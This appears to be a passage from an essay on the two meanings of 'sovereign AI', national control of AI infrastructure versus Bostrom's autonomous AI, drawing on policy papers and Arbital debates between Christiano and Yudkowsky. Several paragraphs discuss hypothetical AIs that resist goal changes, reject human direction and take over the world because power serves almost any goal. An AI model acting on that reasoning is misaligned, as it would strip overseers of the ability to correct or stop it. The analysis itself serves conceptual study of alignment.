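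An earlier version of Envisioning's *Sovereign AI* traced the idea to discussions of artificial general intelligence in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as contributors to the wider debate. The newer version drops both names and gives the year 2021, seven years after Bostrom's book. The most likely explanation is that somebody saw "sovereign AI" in many policy documents and assumed it meant the autonomous kind. But debate about autonomous AI also grew in those years, and the entry cites nothing showing which policy discussions it means. If this is a mix-up, it affects the history of the term but not the definition.

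### Texts that bring the ideas together

Two texts from 2025 ask almost the same question but mean different things by it, and neither stays ambiguous for more than a sentence. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national policy, asks what it truly means "for AI to be sovereign". Taken alone, the question could introduce a discussion of Bostrom, but the paper answers it with four pillars of national control: data, computing, models and norms. In the Hacker News post *What does it mean for AI to be sovereign*, trendinghotai immediately rules out the national meaning with the words "Not legally, not politically". The post then asks whether an intelligence that never governs its own infrastructure or behaviour can be autonomous at all, which is nearer to the self-sovereign meaning.

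Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, explicitly move from one meaning to another. They start with the national meaning, quoting India's ambition to have its own sovereign AI and Nvidia's definition. Then they distinguish two views of sovereignty. As an institution, it is a status that states recognise in one another and deny to everyone else, so even a technology company richer than most countries cannot join the United Nations. As a practice, it consists of doing what sovereigns do, which changes over time. Early modern governments did not collect rubbish, for example, but people now widely expect governments to do so.

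Private contractors already share in the practice of sovereignty, and on this view AI agents could too. An agent that decided asylum cases, for example, would do a sovereign's work without having a sovereign's status. Srivastava and Bullock then consider agents whose goals neither governments nor companies control, and say that in this case "sovereign AI" takes on "an entirely different connotation".

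Srivastava and Bullock make this connection deliberately, but the new connotation is not quite Bostrom's, and they do not cite him. Their uncontrolled agent results from a failure, whereas people might build Bostrom's sovereign on purpose. Srivastava and Bullock also expect that if AI becomes deeply embedded in government, states will claim supreme authority over it more strongly while relying on it for their power, which is more or less the finance minister's position with the economic planner.

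Other writers connect the ideas without changing what the phrase means. UnHerd (2025), in an article on France's AI ambitions, argues that sovereign AI becomes more urgent as governments and companies give AIs more power to make decisions, in fields from utilities to the military. The argument works well for AIs that follow orders, because it matters a great deal whose orders they follow. It is weaker for Bostrom's sovereign, because a country could own every server such a system ran on and still have less influence over it than the people who chose its objective.

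*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper that cites Bostrom on superintelligence, asks whether the human legal order would "remain sovereign" if it faced machines far more capable than people. The paper is about the problem that Bostrom's sovereign would create, but it applies the word "sovereign" to the law rather than to an AI.

A harder case is *Imagine a new country appears overnight*, a short post from February 2026 by Felix Ghauri, who advises organisations on AI. Ghauri starts from a thought experiment by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines a new country of 50 million people, each smarter than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every one of ours, and suggests that a competent security official would see it as the most serious threat in a century. Ghauri then lists national programmes in Chile, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi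 Arabia, and concludes that depending on "someone else's intelligence" endangers national security.

Ghauri uses "sovereignty" only in the national sense and never calls Amodei's imaginary country a sovereign AI, so he has not confused the terms. But he does shift from one danger to another. Fifty million geniuses might threaten a country because of what they decide to do or because of who commands them. Ghauri's remedy, a competent local model in place of a brilliant foreign one, addresses a different danger, dependence on a supplier. It would not do much against the geniuses, since he concedes that none of the national models will beat the leading American ones on benchmarks. Describing the AIs as a country makes this shift easy to miss, because people ordinarily call countries sovereign. Ghauri ends by asking who gets to decide what the model thinks, and owning an AI that acts on its own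 judgment may not settle that question.

Beyond these texts, a search of LessWrong, the EA Forum, news coverage and policy papers has so far found no clear example of a writer who mistakes one meaning for the other. Jang calls "sovereign AI" conceptually ambiguous, and Stanford HAI objects to its incompatible meanings, but both are describing disagreements within the national meaning.

The two meanings would most naturally be confused in the phrase "sovereign superintelligence", but no example of its use for a country's project has turned up either. A search for it leads instead to pieces such as Steven Cash's *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), which discusses President Trump's habit of calling AI "superior intelligence". Cash is concerned with democratic sovereignty. He asks who gets to govern an AI that people regard as their superior, and why Trump seems to think that he alone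 should.

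## How have writers tried to keep the meanings apart?

Alignment researchers argued about the name "sovereign" in the mid-2010s, years before Nvidia adopted it, in comments on Arbital, whose entries the discussion site LessWrong now hosts. Their complaints had nothing to do with countries. According to Arbital's entry on Bostrom's sovereign, if AI could improve itself explosively, building a sovereign would probably produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A commenter, very probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, disagreed and added that "sovereign" was a really bad name. Yudkowsky very probably wrote the reply.

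### The dispute over the name

Christiano thought the word "sovereign" let people reach conclusions without arguing for them. Someone could show that an AI is a sovereign in the sense that it acts on its own preferences, then assume it has every other property people associate with sovereigns. His two examples of such properties were that a sovereign takes no further direction from people and that its builders have to get it right on the first try.

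He argued that neither follows, because an AI's own preferences may refer to human direction. Suppose engineers build an AI whose strongest preference is to run the health service as the ministry would want. It acts on its own preferences, but if the ministry tells it to stop closing rural clinics, it stops because it prefers to obey. Its builders would still have to be careful, though perhaps no more so than with any other AI. This is a fair objection. Builders get only one chance with a sovereign that resists later changes to its goals, but Bostrom's definition does not require a sovereign to resist them.

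Christiano also complained that the typology was incomplete. An AI that lacks a sovereign's properties need not be a genie or an oracle, so nobody can classify an AI by ruling out the other types. *AGI typology*, Arbital's parent entry for the types, says that its list "isn't meant to be exhaustive". That answers the complaint about gaps, but readers can still reason as if the list were complete. Christiano also doubted that the concept of a sovereign was coherent enough to deserve a single name, and suggested separate names for more precise versions of it, such as "fully autonomous agent".

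Yudkowsky had similar qualms about the name and asked whether Christiano had a better one, but he defended the idea behind it. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he saw no reason why an AI that acts on its own goals without constantly consulting people couldn't take over the world. He also saw no reason why even a well-meaning AI would hold back, since power is useful for almost any goal.

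Christiano's view depended on the speed of change. If an AI's capability doubled in a day, in a world otherwise much like the present one, he thought a takeover was perhaps more likely than not. If change sped up everywhere, he thought a singleton might still form eventually, but it would have little more to do with the early AI than with us. The two men disagreed about how AI would develop, and a different name would not have settled that. But the name makes the disagreement easier to miss. A sovereign is ordinarily a ruler, so a reader may assume the point in dispute, that an AI acting on its own will end up ruling.

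They also disagreed about how much the distinction between genies and sovereigns matters for safety. In the comments on Arbital's entry about task-directed AGI, Christiano imagined a genie that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what the user would have said. He argued that this AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the ordinary genie would have failed too. A genie that needed a person for every medium- or long-term decision, however, would quickly become impractical.

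Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie. He wrote that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. A sovereign that decided for itself whether to make burritos would need to get that sort of question right. The distinction needs a name if Yudkowsky is right, but if Christiano is right, any name would mostly draw attention to a distinction that matters less than it seems to.

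The index in Arbital's *AI alignment* now lists the entry as "Autonomous AGI". No known source attributes the change to the dispute, and Arbital's editors may simply have preferred descriptive names, since they also replaced "genie" with "task-directed AGI". The index describes an autonomous AGI as one "intended to neither require nor accept further direction". This description is narrower than Bostrom's definition, under which a sovereign might ask people what they want whenever it is unsure. It also excludes the health-service AI that Christiano had in mind, which does accept direction, so it avoids his objection.

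### Keeping the word and explaining it

Someone who reads that "the country plans to deploy a sovereign AI by 2030" may not know which meaning is intended. The simplest remedy is to define the term where it first appears. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a post by Thomas Cederborg and Chi, does this in its summary, where it defines "Sovereign AI" as "a clever and powerful AI that will act autonomously in the world". It contrasts this with tool AI and with an AI that follows human orders, such as an order to shut down competing AI projects.

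Cederborg and Chi need the term because they want people to examine alignment targets, the goals or values that builders mean to give an AI. They ask what would happen if builders succeeded in giving a sovereign the goals they chose. Their main example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, simulated delegates for every person negotiate in a parliament. For years, nobody noticed that the negotiating rules gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the most influence to those who want to do the most harm. If an AI took orders, people might see the damage and tell it to stop, but a sovereign might carry on.

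The definition is clear to anyone who reads the post from the top, but someone who finds a single sentence from the post in a search result won't see it, and the rest of that sentence could also mislead them. Cederborg and Chi imagine a coalition of governments that controls an order-following AI and has used it to stop all rival projects. In theory the coalition has plenty of time, but one member faces an election, and another's leader wants the important decisions made before leaving office. They might launch a sovereign in a hurry, with whatever alignment target looks best at the time. A policy analyst who read that one of these countries planned to deploy a sovereign AI by 2030 would have little reason to suspect that this meant anything other than a domestic language model.

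A commenter on the post doubted that governments would do this. He expected the US government and its armed forces to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly, even to an AI they believed shared their values. He also suspected that some people were working on sovereigns in secret because admitting it would be unpopular. The phrase isn't unpopular in this way when used in its national sense, and the British government has since used it in the name of a unit.

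Other writers add a qualifier. A LessWrong post from 2023 asked readers to suggest alignment targets for a "sovereign superintelligent AI". If a country "plans to deploy a sovereign superintelligent AI by 2030", the reader can rule out a tax ministry's chatbot. But the country might still be planning a superintelligence that obeys its government and runs on domestic servers, because "superintelligent" describes the AI's capability, not who directs it. The qualifier also excludes weaker systems that Bostrom's definition allows, such as an agent that manages an office as it thinks best.

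The replies to the 2023 post show that the qualifier did not settle what "sovereign" meant, even among alignment researchers. One reply suggested corrigibility, which would make the AI want people to correct it and to switch it off if they chose. Another suggested that the AI set up a process for humans to decide the future, then hand power to that process or remain only as a kind of police. Both proposals give people a continuing say, and Christiano had said an AI's preferences might do this. But neither AI would count as an autonomous AGI under the description in Arbital's index.

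"Self-sovereign" shows better that the AI itself is the sovereign. Arbital's entry used it to explain Bostrom's term, long before it became common for agents that support themselves financially. The word rules out the national meaning, but since Ball's *On the Loose* and similar work, it has suggested this third meaning instead. A reader told that the country will deploy a "self-sovereign AI" may wonder why a government would want an AI that earns its own money.

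### Choosing another word

Christiano's "fully autonomous agent" works better in the test sentence. A country that "plans to deploy a fully autonomous agent by 2030" is clearly planning something that acts without supervision, and nobody would read this as a promise about domestic data centres. But the phrase is far too broad, because it also covers an agent that pays invoices all night unsupervised, which is not a sovereign in Bostrom's sense. "Autonomous" alone is broader still, since it also applies to a drone that finds its own way to an address.

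"Agentic" is worse because it also covers Bostrom's genies. For example, most countries could probably meet a promise to deploy "an agentic AI by 2030" by buying a coding assistant.

Policy writers also use "autonomy" to mean a country's autonomy. Stanford HAI uses the word for the softer version of AI sovereignty, which allows foreign suppliers. The phrase "autonomous AI" is fairly safe, since it means an AI that acts by itself. But "AI autonomy" could refer to the country or the AI, so replacing "sovereignty" with "autonomy" throughout a document would bring back the same ambiguity.

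Some alignment writers prefer to distinguish value-aligned AI from intent-aligned AI. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants, while a value-aligned AI acts on values that its builders hope are good. The commenter who doubted Cederborg and Chi's scenario suggested renaming their subject "value-alignment target analysis", and Cederborg used that name for the rest of his reply. The new name made clear that he was not analysing AIs that merely follow instructions.

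These terms describe an AI's goals, which are related to but distinct from how much freedom it has. A sovereign could have terrible values, and people could build a value-aligned AI and keep it in a box. This is presumably why another writer on the same site describes creating a value-aligned AGI and then releasing it "as a sovereign". The new wording is also ambiguous in the test sentence. If a country says it will deploy "a value-aligned AI by 2030", a policy reader may think of Ray's "value alignment", which concerns a country's political values. The replacement, like the original term, therefore has both a national meaning and an alignment meaning.

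### What policy writers can do

For policy writers, the easiest change is to write "AI sovereignty", as Yew and colleagues and Stanford HAI do. A plan "to achieve AI sovereignty by 2030" sounds like it describes a condition of the country, while "a sovereign AI" sounds like a machine. Because "AI sovereignty" cannot refer to a particular system, an official announcing a specific model still needs another term. The phrase can also be misread, since English grammar does not show whether it means sovereignty over AI, as in "data sovereignty", or sovereignty held by AI, as in "parliamentary sovereignty". A reader of Bostrom could take the plan to mean that AI will be in charge by 2030.

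Naming what the country wants to control is clearer, and Kilo, which makes an AI coding tool, recommends it in a blog post about a LinkedIn poll. The poll asked whether "sovereign AI" means running AI on infrastructure you own or on infrastructure located in your country or region, and the answers split almost evenly. Engineers, infrastructure specialists, chief executives and vendors were all divided. The post does not give the number of respondents, and a poll of people who happened to see it on LinkedIn is weak evidence about anyone else. It does show that people in the industry disagree even about the national or commercial meaning, since the poll did not offer an AI that acts on its own judgment as an answer.

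Kilo advises asking "Sovereign from whom? And in what sense?" and then saying whether the requirement concerns data, infrastructure, the model or legal jurisdiction. The first question is useful even in the United States, which does not depend on foreign cloud companies. According to Lockwood's *Sovereign AI*, the American project Genesis presents itself as sovereign in the sense that commercial interests such as cloud providers do not own its infrastructure.

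The test sentence could become "The country plans to run a language model in publicly owned data centres on its own territory by 2030." This removes the ambiguity largely because data centres do not have goals, so nobody will imagine one setting its own policy. Calling the model sovereign is riskier, because "a sovereign model" could still mean one that answers to nobody. The new sentence is longer and would make a poor slogan, and a minister may dislike it because it is easy to check.

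Even the longer sentence specifies only who controls the infrastructure. It would still be accurate if the invented system that runs the national economy were housed in those same data centres. If that is the plan, the writer has to say so, perhaps with "The country plans to let an AI run economic policy on its own judgment by 2030." Adding the word "sovereign" to that sentence would only confuse readers.

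### Warnings about the other meaning

No alignment text found for this report explicitly warns readers about the national meaning. Arbital's entry comes closest. It says that "sovereign" should not be confused with a singleton or with any particular kind of social governance. That would cover a national government, but the entry predates the use of "sovereign AI" as a slogan for countries. The related entries in the EA Forum's *Sovereign AI* distinguish Bostrom's sovereign from his other types of AI, but not from a national programme.

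The Hacker News post by trendinghotai still has the clearest exclusion, but it did not help much, because trendinghotai then describes sovereignty as "self-witnessing" and asks what an AI would bond to. The only person to reply within a few hours said the phrase "doesn't mean anything" and that terms like "sovereign" and "alignment" mostly make marketing look scientific.

Policy writers, like alignment writers, have tried to clear up vagueness within one meaning of "sovereign AI", not confusion between the two. Stanford HAI and Kilo both ask for more precise language, but to separate one kind of national or corporate control from another. Christiano wanted to separate an AI's freedom of action from assumptions about its power, and Cederborg and Chi wanted to separate sovereigns from AIs that follow orders. Where these distinctions also prevent confusion between the two meanings, it is mostly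 by accident.
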